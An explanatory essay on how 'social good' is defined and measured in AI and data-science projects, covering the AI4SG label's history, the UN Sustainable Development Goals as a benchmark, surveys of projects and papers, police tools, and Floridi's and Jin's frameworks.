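# Social good as a goal of AI and computing projects: who defines it and how it is measured

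## What "social good" refers to in computing projects

In computing, social good is the benefit to people or the natural world that a project names as its purpose. The phrase is most familiar from "AI for social good" (AI4SG), a label under which researchers, companies, charities and governments run AI projects with such a purpose. One project built a model to predict which children in Chicago were at risk of lead poisoning, so that inspectors could visit their homes first. Another plans game wardens' patrol routes to deter elephant poachers. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Shi, Wang and Fang, 2020) describes AI4SG as a research theme and collects more than 1,000 papers on it.

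The phrase's meaning is much less settled. In *‘AI for Social Good,’ is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet reviewed the literature and found very few concise definitions. They considered many of these "broad, aspirational, and hollow", such as one that equates social good with human wellbeing on a large scale.

### How the label spread

In March 2013 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google, and the data scientist Rayid Ghani came up with Data Science for Social Good, a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago in which young data scientists would work for governments and non-profits. When Velez, Gee and Ghani (2013) announced it that May, they complained that too many data scientists spent their days "optimizing ads instead of bettering lives". About 550 people applied for roughly three dozen places. The Schmidt Family Foundation funded the programme, and the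 first summer's fellows worked on 12 projects with 20 partners, including the Chicago Transit Authority and a public school district, according to Data Science for Social Good's *Program seeks fellows, mentors and partners*. Georgia Tech, the University of Washington and IBM later started programmes on the same model.

The founders were not attached to the term "data science" in the name. They wrote that it was the current buzzword and that "analytics", "machine learning" or "data mining" would have done as well. The wording was similarly loose a year later at KDD, a leading academic conference on data mining, which took social good as its 2014 theme with Bloomberg as partner. Wang's *Data Science for Social Good* gives the theme as "Data Science for Social Good", while Perlich, the conference's co-chair, remembered it as "Data Mining for Social Good". Perlich's *Data Science Can Help Change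 the World* describes the aim as connecting the 2,000 or more data scientists who attended with non-governmental organisations. *AI for Not Bad* (Moore, 2019) quotes a definition of the theme, "applying data science to improve civic and social outcomes", which does not specify which outcomes or what counts as improving them.

"AI" soon replaced "data science". In June 2016 the White House's science office, the Computing Community Consortium (a US body that promotes computing research) and the main American AI association held a workshop in Washington on AI for social good. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Hager, Drobnis and colleagues, 2017), the report that followed, contains one of the few explicit definitions from those years. It defines the term as work that helps large numbers of people and improves their quality of life, through education, safety, health and their surroundings,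 even though it "may not have direct economic impact or return". It adds that AI research had mostly neglected these areas. The term therefore served to direct researchers towards problems that the market was not paying anyone to solve.

The United Nations brought the label to a wider audience in June 2017, when its agency for digital technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva with the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions. Over 500 people came, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), and the organisers linked the summit's purpose to the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2015. In July 2026 the summit and a sister forum in the same week drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close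 with global push* (2026). The programme had also widened by then. ITU's *Geneva becomes world’s capital of AI in July* (2026) advertised sessions on health care and food security alongside demonstrations of brain-computer interfaces and computing in space.

Companies also adopted the wording. Moore noted that by 2019 Google, Facebook, IBM and Intel all had web pages on "AI for social good", and Microsoft had one on "AI for good". Much like Hager and colleagues, Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues (2021), members of Microsoft's programme, wrote in *Becoming Good at AI for Good* that this work differs from commercial work because non-profits, social enterprises and governments define the problems and what counts as solving them more often than the market does. Few people seem to have thought the choice between "good", "social good" and "common good" mattered. For example, in *AI for the Common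 Good?!*, Berendt (2018) surveyed 99 papers, abstracts and slide sets from four venues with different names and asked the same questions of all of them.

The most recent major use of the term was at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of intergovernmental AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the closing declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). One of its seven pillars is "economic growth and social good", but the declaration does not define "social good". Under that heading, the signatories credit the wide adoption of AI with great potential for economic and social development, and describe a voluntary platform for copying successful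 uses from one region to another.

This is a considerable shift from the 2017 definition, in which Hager and colleagues used "social good" for benefits that might bring no economic return. The New Delhi signatories put social and economic benefits under one heading and offered no test for telling them apart. By that standard, almost any AI product that sells well could count as social good.

### Terms that sound like social good

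Economists use "public good" to mean a good that is both non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable if its provider has no practical way to keep people from using it. A flood siren is a fair example because everyone in the valley hears it, and one household hearing it doesn't stop another from hearing it too. Much of what projects call social good is not a public good in this sense. An hour of a nurse's advice may do a great deal of good, but the nurse can give that hour to only one patient and can turn others away.

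In political philosophy, the "common good" usually means what members of a community share and have reason to want as members, such as honest courts or a clean river. A project can help a thousand people individually without improving anything they share. AI laboratories have not consistently distinguished the common good from social good. Moore observed that one laboratory used the term "common good", another "social good" and a third "humanity" to describe much the same ambition.

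Responsible AI and ethical AI are easier to separate from social good, at least in principle, because they concern how people build and run a system, whatever its purpose. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, which mostly cover fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency. A bank's model for pricing car loans could meet all of these without claiming a social purpose, while a charity with an admirable purpose could build a model that leaks its clients' medical records. In practice, writers use the terms interchangeably, and Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet doubted that the various phrases had distinct meanings. This confusion allows a project to present evidence of responsible practice, such as removing names from its data, as if it showed that people were better off.

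"Beneficial AI" is a still broader term, which usually refers to the hope that AI as a whole will turn out well for humanity, including systems not yet built. Hager and colleagues deliberately separated the two ideas. They accepted that the future safety of AI was a legitimate concern, but asked researchers not to overlook what AI could do for people in the near term. In this usage, an AI4SG project has a specific purpose and is meant to help specific people, so an outsider can ask whether it did.

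### Good for someone, and good in fact

An invented example, similar to a system researchers have tried in India, helps show the remaining distinctions. A charity sends recorded health advice by telephone to 10,000 pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening after a few weeks. A personal call from a health worker brings some back, but the staff can make only 500 of these calls a month. The charity asks a technical team to build a model that selects which women to call.

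Even if each call is good for the mother who receives it, judging whether the arrangement is good overall is harder, because every call to one mother is a call that another does not get. The staff might help more mothers by phoning women in the city, who pick up at the first attempt, than by spending the month trying to reach women in remote villages, who have fewer alternatives. Two people could agree on every fact about the calls and still disagree about whom the staff should phone. Moore demanded that anyone working for "the good" say which good, and for whom. The affected people, meaning those whose lives the system changes, include a village mother who no longer gets a call, even though she never used the model and may not know it exists.

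Good intentions do not guarantee that a project does good. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet discuss the automation of welfare payments, which governments have presented as an improvement for everyone. An automated system can suspend a person's benefits by mistake and leave them to fight the bureaucracy to get the money back. In India, a man starved to death after a technical fault with the identity card that entitled him to food. A project's effects can also differ from its purpose long after its designers have moved on. Moore describes data that officials collected to direct help to people on parole, which was later used in a model to estimate how likely offenders were to commit another crime.

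### The vocabulary of measurement

Before any data scientist arrived, the charity had made an important decision, that the problem was mothers who stop listening and the remedy was a well-targeted call. This is framing, the choice of what counts as the problem, who is to benefit and what would count as success. The charity could have framed the problem differently. The messages may arrive when the husband has the phone, the clinic may be a day's walk away, or 500 calls may be too few and the charity may need more staff.

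Practical limits favour some framings of a problem over others. In its current guidance for partners, the Chicago fellowship asks for a concrete decision, such as whom to prioritise for outreach, that a team can improve in 12 weeks with detailed historical data about individuals (Data Science for Social Good, 2026). Its organisers say they cannot solve poverty in a summer. The rule seems sensible for a short programme, but it means that a project can address whom to phone and probably not why there are so few health workers. Sometimes the technical team changes the question later. Kshirsagar and colleagues describe a partner that wanted a model to detect writers' intent in very short texts. With little data and no labels, they agreed to sort the texts by topic instead, which was useful to the partner but answered a different question.

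Suppose the charity decides that calls should go to the mothers who most need support. Need is a construct, an abstract quality that can be measured only indirectly. Hager and colleagues acknowledged that this problem is common: "Much of what we'd like to affect cannot be directly measured or controlled." One of their examples was the happiness of pupils in a school. Operationalisation means turning the abstract goal into something a team can observe, count or optimise. The charity's team might decide that a mother needs a call if she is likely to hear less than a quarter of next month's messages. Listening time is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for need.

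Listening time as a proxy can mislead in both directions. One mother may hang up because she has already heard the advice from her sister, a nurse, while another listens to the whole message but cannot afford the bus to the clinic. Even a model that predicted listening time perfectly would send the call to the first mother, although the second needs more help, so improving the model's accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

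The last group of terms describes results. An output is what the project produces, in this case a monthly list of names and 500 calls. An outcome is what changes for people. If the charity tracks attendance at the next check-up, the outcome might be that 300 of the 500 mothers go. Impact is how much of that change the project caused. Measuring it requires the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the project. If 280 of those mothers would have gone anyway, the calls produced 20 extra visits. An evaluator can't observe the 280 directly, because the same woman cannot both get a call and not get one, and so has to estimate the number from similar mothers whom the staff did not phone.

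The answer also depends on what the result is compared with. Suppose the staff had instead called 500 people picked at random, and those calls had produced 15 extra visits. Calls to the people on the model's list produced 20, so the calls deserve credit for 20 visits but the model added only five. The project could accurately report both that 300 mothers attended that month and that the model led to five more visits.

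Published success stories mix these levels. The 2017 workshop report, for example, describes a model that flags police officers at risk of harmful incidents with the public. It correctly identified 10 to 20% more such officers than the existing system and cut false alarms by 50 to 60%. Those figures describe the quality of an output. Fewer injuries would be an outcome, which Hager and colleagues hoped for but gave no measurement of. They did report an outcome for adaptive traffic lights in Pittsburgh, a 25% fall in travel times. They argued that the field ought to measure "real impact", and admitted that such work rarely fits the six-month cycle of AI conferences. Data Science for Social Good now tells prospective partners that a technically successful model "is not the goal", and asks them at the outset how they will evaluate the effect.

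The charity, like anyone running a project of this kind, has to answer three questions, and does so even if nobody writes the answers down. The first is what counts as good, which could be more listening, more check-ups, healthier children, or a fairer share of attention for women in remote villages. The second is who decides this. It could be the designers, who choose the problem, the method and the measure of success; the funder; the charity, as a community organisation that speaks for the mothers; or the mothers themselves. The third is what would show that the project had achieved that good.

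## Social good defined by subject area and by the UN goals

The most common way to define social good is to list subject areas. A project then qualifies if it works on health, poverty, education, the climate or something similar, or if its partner is a charity or a government agency. People use this definition in passing, when they choose conference themes or decide which projects may apply for a grant, and seldom argue for it.

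In *AI for the Common Good?!*, Berendt examined how four influential initiatives described their purpose. The Chicago fellowship promised projects "with social impact". Berendt pointed out that this excludes very little, because search engines, large social networks and state surveillance programmes also have social impact. The description was specific only where it named fields (education, health, energy, transport) and partners (governments and non-profits). The organisers of SoGood, a workshop series, listed more fields, from disaster relief to data journalism, and also admitted businesses whose main focus was social good. A 2017 symposium of the main American AI association asked for societal challenges that AI researchers had neglected. ITU's summit in Geneva referred to the UN's goals.

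Berendt did find that these descriptions share a feature. The people who benefit from such projects generally don't pay for them, so the work has no market price to show its worth, and "social good" stands in for one. This helps explain why the lists mostly name fields where many people need help they cannot buy, but it does not settle borderline cases. Berendt asked whether any contribution of AI to better medicine counts as social good, or whether the medicine must also reach people who could not otherwise afford it, and listing "health" as a theme does not answer that question.

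Naming a partner also leaves much of what counts as social good undefined. In the 99 conference contributions that Berendt surveyed, the large majority of teams took their problem from an outside partner, which usually supplied the data as well. Almost all pursued one social goal and one computational goal, and did not discuss other ways to see the problem. Berendt gives the example of "the drug problem", which could mean that people take drugs, that users commit crimes, that users die early, or even that there are not enough drugs. Public bodies have backed projects that address different versions of this problem. In Scotland, researchers used data to show how often addicts died of overdoses soon after leaving prison. People at risk received emergency kits with an antidote, and deaths fell. Elsewhere, police use software that recommends where to patrol for drugs.

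Berendt's coding of the 99 contributions was exploratory and simple, and many of the documents were slide sets or short abstracts with no room to discuss alternatives that a team had considered and dropped. The figures may therefore reflect how people write up projects as much as how they run them.

Conference organisers still define social good by listing subjects. IJCAI's *Call For Papers And Projects (AI And Social Good)*, for the August 2026 meeting of a leading AI conference, has eleven themes, including education, public health and smart cities. One theme, "Interdisciplinary Approaches to AI for Social Good", is circular, and the organisers also welcome suitable work outside the list. However, they have made the partner requirement much stricter. Authors must state the problem they address, who their partners are and what each partner does in the project, how the team evaluates its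 methods, and the real-world impact. The organisers reject submissions that leave this out. These requirements seem to me more useful than the themes because a reviewer can check the answers.

### The Sustainable Development Goals as a benchmark

The UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) offer a firmer list. *AI for social good* (Tomašev, Cornebise and colleagues, 2020) describes the movement as one of partnerships that apply AI to the SDGs. In 2021, four researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute who had built a database of such projects proposed equating AI for social good with AI that supports the SDGs. They had defined social good as helping with a social or environmental problem without causing new harm, and they needed a way to decide which problems count.

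They conceded that plenty of good projects fall outside the goals. Support for a goal is therefore a reason to count a project as social good, but not a requirement.

The Oxford group claimed five advantages for the goals. The goals have clear boundaries and come with established ways to measure progress. Governments have agreed on them, so they are less open to the charge that they reflect one culture's values. Comparing projects across several goals can show where the projects help one another. Finally, planners can count projects by goal to see which goals get too little attention, and the count may help explain why.

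The UN goals include economic growth, industry and infrastructure, so they cover much ordinary business. It is also hard to say which goal a project serves. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) had two language models label 177 papers by goal under identical instructions. On average, the goals that both models chose for a paper made up about two thirds of all the goals that either chose. The models' agreement was 0.60 for the goals and 0.79 for the technical type of system, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

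All 193 UN members adopted the goals in 2015, and in 2021 the goals could fairly be called the nearest thing to a worldwide consensus. But in March 2025 the United States announced that it "rejects and denounces" them, as Global News' *U.S. rejects 2030 UN goals on ending poverty, tackling climate change* reported. The announcement came during a vote on a resolution from Bahrain about an international day of peaceful coexistence. According to the UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), the American delegation objected that the goals advance "soft global governance" and conflict with US sovereignty. In the United States' *Explanation of vote* at a later session on disarmament, the delegation distanced itself from passages in at least 16 resolutions because of text on the goals, gender or a related UN pact.

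The United States has rejected the goals, but the vast majority of UN members remain committed to them, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds* (2026). One country's rejection hardly makes a goal such as clean water controversial, but designers can no longer present the goals as common ground to the government of the United States, where Google, IBM and Microsoft have their headquarters. The goals also run only until 2030, and SDSN's *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that formal talks on what should follow them begin in 2027.

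Country-level measurement has improved a great deal. The United Nations' *With fewer than five years to 2030, a decisive final push*, from July 2026, reports data for nearly every indicator, whereas only half had any ten years earlier. Of the 169 targets, 139 now have trend data. Among these, 36% are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are moving too slowly and 15% have fallen below their 2015 level. But these numbers describe whole populations. A country's maternal death rate can fall because of a new road or a better harvest, and a charity that telephones a few thousand women is too small to change it. Global assessments also depend on the threshold used. SDSN puts the share of targets on track at 16.5%, less than half the UN's figure, which also includes moderate progress.

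Projects can help one another, but Tomašev and colleagues warned that work that benefits one goal can damage another. Suppose farmers use a model to schedule irrigation, and harvests rise while the river runs low for villages downstream. The project advances "zero hunger" but sets back "clean water and sanitation". Tomašev and colleagues advise teams to aim for a net positive effect on as many goals as possible, without avoidable harm to the rest. However, to calculate a net effect, a team needs a rate for trading food against water, which the goals do not provide. I think the goals still have a weaker advantage, since a team that goes through all 17 is more likely to notice the harm to the water supply.

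### The 108 projects of 2021

The case for the goals as a planning tool depends on a count, and the Oxford group made one. Between July 2018 and November 2020 they searched academic databases, government press releases, patent filings and existing lists of projects. To qualify, a project had to meet five criteria:

- It addressed at least one of the 17 goals, whether or not its designers mentioned them.
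- It relied on some actual form of AI.
- People had built it and used it in the field for at least six months.
- Some document recorded a positive impact.
- There was little or no evidence of harmful side effects.

The group excluded projects that companies ran alone with entirely proprietary systems, and found 108 that qualified. Every goal had at least one project, and health had the most. Climate action came fourth with 28, only four of which were based in the Global South. Gender equality, international partnerships, and peace and justice each had fewer than five.

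The six-month rule is strict and excludes many prototypes. The impact rule is much weaker, because a website or newspaper story could document the impact just as a scientific article could. A charity could therefore qualify by describing its own success on a web page, even if nobody had compared the people it helped with anyone else. A project can most easily satisfy the rule about side effects if nobody has looked for them. Because the group included only apparent successes, its count cannot show how often such projects succeed.

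The researchers acknowledged that work on a goal does not guarantee success, that much of the impact was local or at an early stage, and that someone still had to assess the projects against the SDG indicators. So although they recommended the goals partly for their metrics, they did not use those metrics to choose or rank the projects.

The low count for peace and justice could mean that the goal is neglected or that AI has little to offer there. The Oxford group leaned towards the second explanation. They suggested that such goals are harder to turn into a well-defined technical problem than the allocation of water or energy, and that designers have fewer existing tools to adapt. If they were right, extra money might achieve little. In 2026 SDSN listed peace and justice among the four goals that are particularly off track, along with sustainable cities, life below water and life on land,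 but this doesn't show that AI would help, because a goal can be far off track for reasons that software can't address.

### The 112 papers of 2026

Researchers have since begun to propose AI agents for social good. These systems plan, use tools and act over a series of steps, whereas many older projects only produced a prediction. Researchers still usually describe social good in terms of the SDGs. The organisers of a 2026 track at ACM GoodIT, a conference on technology for social good, ask how agents can "genuinely serve Social Good" and advance the goals.

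In May 2026 Nemkova and colleagues published a survey of this work. They searched four academic platforms with queries for each of the 17 goals, found 177 candidates and kept 112 papers from 2015 to 2026, most of them from 2023 or later. For each paper they recorded eight things, including the goals it served, whether it named a place, and how close the system was to real use. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, labelled every candidate from its title and abstract. One researcher then labelled 50 papers without seeing the models' labels. The final data use the researcher's labels for those 50 papers and one model's labels for the other 62.

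In 82 of the 112 papers (73%), the title and abstract named no place at all. The share differed sharply between groups of goals:

| Group of goals | Papers | Named any place, "global" included | Named a specific place or population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and welfare (SDGs 1–3) | 38 | 14 (37%) | 6 (16%) |
| Physical and ecological (SDGs 6, 7, 11, 13–15) | 25 | 10 (40%) | 3 (12%) |
| Institutional and social (SDGs 4, 5, 8–10, 12, 16, 17) | 47 | 6 (13%) | 0 (0%) |

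The coding in the middle column is loose, because a paper that claimed to apply to the whole world counted as naming a place. Even so, if the groups did not differ, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in 80 samples. Under the strict coding in the last column, none of the 47 institutional papers named a country, city, region or particular population.

Nemkova and colleagues interpret this as a kind of moral abstraction, in which researchers treat good institutions as the same everywhere but treat health and ecology as matters of particular places. That seems backwards, because a malaria test works in much the same way on either side of a border, while an agent that helps people appeal a benefits decision has to follow one country's law. Hardcastle, Raman and colleagues similarly argue in *Rethinking AI for Good* (2025) that much of the literature detaches AI from its social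 setting, and that nobody can infer "the good" from an association with the SDGs.

The finding that no paper in the institutional group names a specific place is uncertain, partly because of how the researchers grouped the papers. A paper could serve several goals, and they put each one in the group of its lowest-numbered goal. When they looked at SDG 16 (peace, justice and strong institutions) alone, one paper of 39 named a specific place. When they moved SDG 11, on cities, into the institutional group, 3 of 64 papers did, and the difference between the groups on this strict measure was no longer statistically significant. Nemkova and colleagues also report that 14 papers name a specific place, but the three groups contain only nine of them, and they do not account for the other five. If most of those five belonged in the institutional group, the strict contrast would largely disappear,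 but the broader contrast, 13% against 37 to 40%, would remain.

The other main finding is that only 28 of the 112 papers (25%) reported any deployment or test with real users. Of these, 23 reported small-scale tests, which could mean a study with a few recruited volunteers, and five reported deployments in the field. Most of the remaining papers described a concept or a simulation. The lack of real-world testing and deployment was similar across the groups Nemkova and colleagues compared, although they had expected it to be concentrated in some of them. Papers that named a place reported deployment or testing 29% of the time and the others 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Papers on newer systems built on language models reported it about as often as papers on older designs.

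The survey used only titles and abstracts, so a paper that first mentions Nairobi on its third page counts as naming no place. It therefore shows how researchers present their work, and only indirectly what they did. On 50 papers that a person checked, which deliberately included many difficult cases, GPT-4o's labels matched that person's 70% of the time for place and 70% for deployment. The researchers then checked by hand whether each of the 112 papers named a place, but they report no such check for deployment, so I trust the deployment figures somewhat less. They did not try to measure whether any of the systems had helped anyone.

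### How peace and justice went from rare to most frequent

SDG 16, which covers peace, justice and strong institutions, accounted for fewer than five of the 108 projects in the Oxford group's count. In the 2026 survey, it accounted for 39 of 112 papers, the most of any goal, followed by health with 22. This difference alone doesn't show that the field became more interested in institutions between the two counts.

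Most of the difference probably comes from what each group counted. The Oxford group required six months of use in the field. Nemkova and colleagues also accepted concepts and simulations, and found only five field deployments across all 17 goals. A survey using the Oxford rules would therefore have found at most five projects on peace and justice among these papers, about as few as in 2021.

Looser rules probably help SDG 16 in particular, because a researcher can describe an agent that advises a ministry without the ministry's consent, but needs that consent to run it there for six months. The 2026 search also included queries about checking misinformation and supporting decisions in public services, and both fit easily under this goal. Language models may have contributed too. If the Oxford group was right that institutional problems are hard to formalise, these models have removed some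 of the difficulty, because a designer can now state such a problem in ordinary words, though the resulting system may not work. About two thirds of the 112 papers date from 2024 or later.

A planner who relied on the 2021 count would conclude that peace and justice needed more projects, but might decide from the 2026 count that it had plenty. Both counts are by SDG, so using the goals did not prevent the mistake.

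### Two police tools with the same goal

The targets under SDG 16 include reducing violence and making institutions more accountable, so police work clearly falls under this goal. Policing is also a hard case for any definition of social good by subject area, because a tool that monitors the police and a tool that assists them can both fit the goal.

Researchers at the University of Chicago built the model from the 2017 workshop report that flags police officers at risk of harmful incidents. Shi and colleagues write that it uses 432 features, such as an officer's past incidents, training and patrol neighbourhood, to predict whether the officer will have an "adverse event" within a year. According to *Aequitas* (2018), such events range from the use of deadly force to discourtesy towards a victim's family. The police department had the resources to intervene with about a tenth of its officers,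 for example through training or counselling. It piloted the system in 2016 and adopted it in November 2017. In the evaluation, 28 of the 100 officers the model ranked as most at risk had an adverse event.

The other tool predicts where crimes will happen so that police can patrol there. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports a field trial in Pittsburgh that aimed to prevent homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

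Both tools concern public safety, involve a public agency as partner, and fit under SDG 16. They could also work against each other, because more patrols mean more encounters between officers and residents, and some of those may be the kind that the Chicago tool is meant to prevent. Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, noted that the label "social good" covers both work to hold police to account and work to help them predict and classify crimes, and suggested that the field relies on rough equations such as "crime=bad". Green's example is harder to defend than the Pittsburgh trial. A paper from a research centre at the University of Southern California classified crimes in Los Angeles as gang-related, using police gang data that Green calls notoriously biased. Green argues that many residents affected by gang policing would consider such a project harmful, whatever its designers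 intended.

Two crime-prediction tools can share a method, a partner and a goal and still affect a neighbourhood very differently, so a tool cannot be judged good or bad only by whether it monitors the police or assists them. The Pittsburgh researchers argued that perhaps the most important influence on a programme's social effects is what officers do once they arrive, and they reaffirmed the department's policy of community-oriented policing during these patrols. They also chose to predict serious violent crimes, which people tend to report. As Berendt explains, software trained on drug arrests can instead send officers back to streets where they have already made many arrests, and the new arrests then appear to confirm the prediction.

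The same is true of the Chicago tool. Hager and colleagues valued it for the injuries it might prevent, whereas Shi and colleagues describe the problem it addresses as a challenge to the police's reputation and effective operation. A chief who cared mainly about reputation could use the same scores to move risky officers to districts where residents rarely complain. The model would be just as accurate, and the project would still come under SDG 16.

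A list of areas is useful for sorting projects. A funder can use one to find work on malaria, a conference can send a paper to reviewers who know the subject, and a researcher can see roughly where effort is going. But a list gives a resident of Pittsburgh no reason to think that either police tool has done any good. That depends on whether fewer people are hurt than would have been without the tool, who gets stopped and searched, and how much stopping and searching is acceptable to prevent those injuries.

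## Social good defined as benefit minus harm

Other definitions of social good set a project's subject aside and look at what it improves and what harm it does. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, gave one of the fullest. By their definition, work on an AI system counts as AI4SG if people design, build and use the system so as to do at least one of two things:

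- prevent, mitigate or resolve problems that harm human life or the natural world
- enable developments that are socially preferable or environmentally sustainable

Three of the four authors also belonged to the Oxford group that counted 108 projects. In 2021 that group published its own version, which keeps both clauses almost unchanged and adds a third requiring projects to avoid introducing new forms of harm or amplifying existing disparities and inequities.

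### The definitions clause by clause

The first clause is easy to meet. A project can meet it even if it eases a problem only very slightly or costs ten times as much as a remedy without AI. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that AI will often not be the most effective way to tackle a social problem, but their definition does not exclude a project on that ground.

The second clause covers improvements where nothing was wrong before, such as an app that identifies birdsong. A project has to meet only one of the clause's two conditions, so a wind farm planned with AI could qualify by being environmentally sustainable, even if everyone who lived beside it would have preferred something else.

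The 2020 definition does not mention harm that the project itself causes. In the surrounding text, however, Floridi and colleagues call benefit necessary but insufficient and warn that new risks or harms may "offset" it, which sounds like subtracting harm from benefit. The third clause of the 2021 definition is instead a condition that a project either meets or fails, however much good it does. On a literal reading, a system fails if it prevents a hundred deaths but causes one minor injury of a new kind. A system that causes more of a familiar harm, such as wrongful arrests, could pass as long as it did not widen a disparity.

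The Oxford group probably intended neither result. Just before the formal definition, they describe success more broadly, as progress on a problem without creating new harms or worsening old ones. Their survey was more lenient and accepted projects with minimal evidence of side effects. A funder applying the 2021 definition would have to choose among these three rules, and few large projects would pass the strictest.

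### Who does the preferring

*Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018) presents "socially preferable" as the last in a series of filters. Designers start with what is feasible, then favour what is environmentally sustainable, then what is socially acceptable, and ideally choose what is socially preferable. Law and human rights limit the choice throughout. Floridi wanted social preferability to do for digital society what sustainability does for the natural world, but admitted that it "may be just a placeholder for a better idea to come".

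The article supports two readings of "socially preferable". The term could mean whatever the public prefers, because Floridi writes that moral evaluation shapes public opinion and "hence the socially acceptable or preferable". It could also mean whatever is in fact better, because Floridi equates socially preferable outcomes with securing a technology's benefits while limiting its harms, and observes that the public sometimes rejects good solutions. If most Scots had disapproved of giving overdose antidote kits to people leaving prison, the kits would still have saved lives, so they would have been socially preferable only on the second reading.

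If the public's preference decides the question, someone still has to find out what the public prefers. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides this task into three decisions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum was writing about AI systems that learn their values from society, and uses a self-driving car as an example. One study found that such a car's energy use per mile varies by 13% depending on how it is programmed. If the car learns how fast to drive only from its passengers, the people exposed to its pollution have no standing.

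Baum concludes that society has no single aggregate view for designers to discover, because different ways of asking people for their views and combining them produce different answers. Designers also cannot avoid the three decisions by putting them to a public vote, because someone must first decide who can vote. In the United States, for example, men voted to give women the vote.

Floridi and colleagues cite Baum's framework in their closing pages and leave most of these questions to future research. Their definition therefore depends on a preference but gives no way to identify it. A year earlier, Floridi (2019) had described the European Union's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI as the closest thing the EU had to a public standard for socially good AI. An expert group wrote those guidelines, so using them as the standard leaves much of the decision about what is preferable to experts.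 The public could be asked directly, but people disagree. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Making good* (2025) drew on discussions with the public, and its researchers singled out facial recognition in policing and AI in social care as subjects on which feelings were especially strong, unexpected or contested.

### The seven factors

Besides defining AI4SG, Floridi and colleagues wanted to know what successful projects have in common. They searched five databases, collected 27 projects, including some failures, and chose seven as the most representative. From these they derived seven factors for designers. In plainer words than theirs, a team should:

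1. State requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and test them in small steps from the laboratory outwards. The team behind the anti-poaching patrol planner assumed fairly flat ground, and learned in the field that its "optimal" routes were wrong.
2. Guard against people who manipulate the data, and against indicators that accompany a problem without causing it. A police officer who knows that a risk score counts recent uses of force can be careful for ten days until the count returns to zero.
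3. Consult the people whom the system affects, and let them ignore or change its advice. When an obstacle blocked a suggested patrol route, the planner could not offer another, so wardens had to stop using it.
4. Explain results in terms that suit the recipient, and by default make the system's purpose known. Staff at homeless shelters used a model to choose young people for HIV education. They found its network diagrams counter-intuitive, because they expected the best-connected youths to be the best choice.
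5. Respect the level of consent that applies to personal data. One team monitored hand hygiene in hospitals with depth images, which conceal people's identities, instead of ordinary video.
6. Remove personal characteristics that are irrelevant to the outcome, but keep those that inclusion or safety requires. A virtual teaching assistant congratulated men who said they were expecting a baby and ignored women who said the same.
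7. Leave people able to decide for themselves what things mean, which Floridi and colleagues call "human-friendly semanticisation". Software can remind a patient with Alzheimer's disease to take medicine, so that the carer has more time for company and less need to nag.

Floridi and colleagues call these factors necessary only in the sense that a team must think carefully about each one. The team may then leave a factor out if it has a clear and morally defensible reason.

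Floridi and colleagues deny that the factors are sufficient, for several reasons. The list assumes that a project brings some benefit but includes no test for it, and even a real benefit may come with greater harm. The factors also conflict. For example, explaining a risk score clearly serves the fourth factor but makes the score easier to manipulate, which the second is meant to prevent. Floridi and colleagues do not rank the factors, so each team has to balance them for its own setting. They therefore reject a checklist, and consider it "needlessly reductive" to sort projects into those that are for social good and those that are not. The Oxford group did sort projects in roughly this way a year later.

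The evidence for the seven recommendations is thin. Floridi and colleagues chose the seven cases partly for their potential to corroborate the factors, so the cases illustrate the recommendations but cannot test them. They did not compare projects that followed the recommendations with projects that ignored them. The advice is still sensible, and most of the examples describe mistakes that a team could have avoided. But a team could follow all seven recommendations while building a service for people who were already well off, because none of the factors is a reason to choose poorer users instead.

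### Scale times impact

Jin, Chauhan and colleagues (2021) asked in *How Good Is NLP?* which technology a given team, with its particular skills, should work on to do the most good. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language.

Citing the philosopher John Broome, they hold that social good depends on the people, the time and the state of the world. Saving energy, for example, is usually good, but not for someone who falls ill in a cold room. To judge an act's direct effects, they suggest rating the act on three criteria: whether it respects duties and rules, its consequences, and the character it expresses. The team then combines the ratings, favouring acts with balanced scores and rejecting any act that is completely unacceptable on one of the three.

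For a technology *t* that people already use, Jin and colleagues then give a formula:

*I*(*t*) = Σ scale(*t*) × impact(*t*)

The sum covers every aspect of life that the technology affects. Suppose a translation tool improves 10,000 clinic appointments, with two units of benefit each, and exposes private details in another 100, with 30 units of harm each. Its impact is 20,000 − 3,000 = 17,000 units.

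Most research is further from use, so a second formula traces it forwards to the products that may result:

*I*(*t*) = Σ *p*(*x*) × *c*(*x*) × *I*(*x*)

Here *x* is a possible product, *p* is the chance that someone succeeds in building it, and *c* is the contribution of the earlier research. If a method for analysing sentences has a 20% chance of leading to the translation tool, and its contribution to the tool would be one tenth, its impact through that tool is 0.2 × 0.1 × 17,000 = 340.

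A positive score is not enough to justify a project. The team should also ask how much its own extra effort would add, which may be little in a crowded field, and what it would give up by not working on the best alternative. If another project would add 500 units and this one would add 340, choosing this one gives up 160 units.

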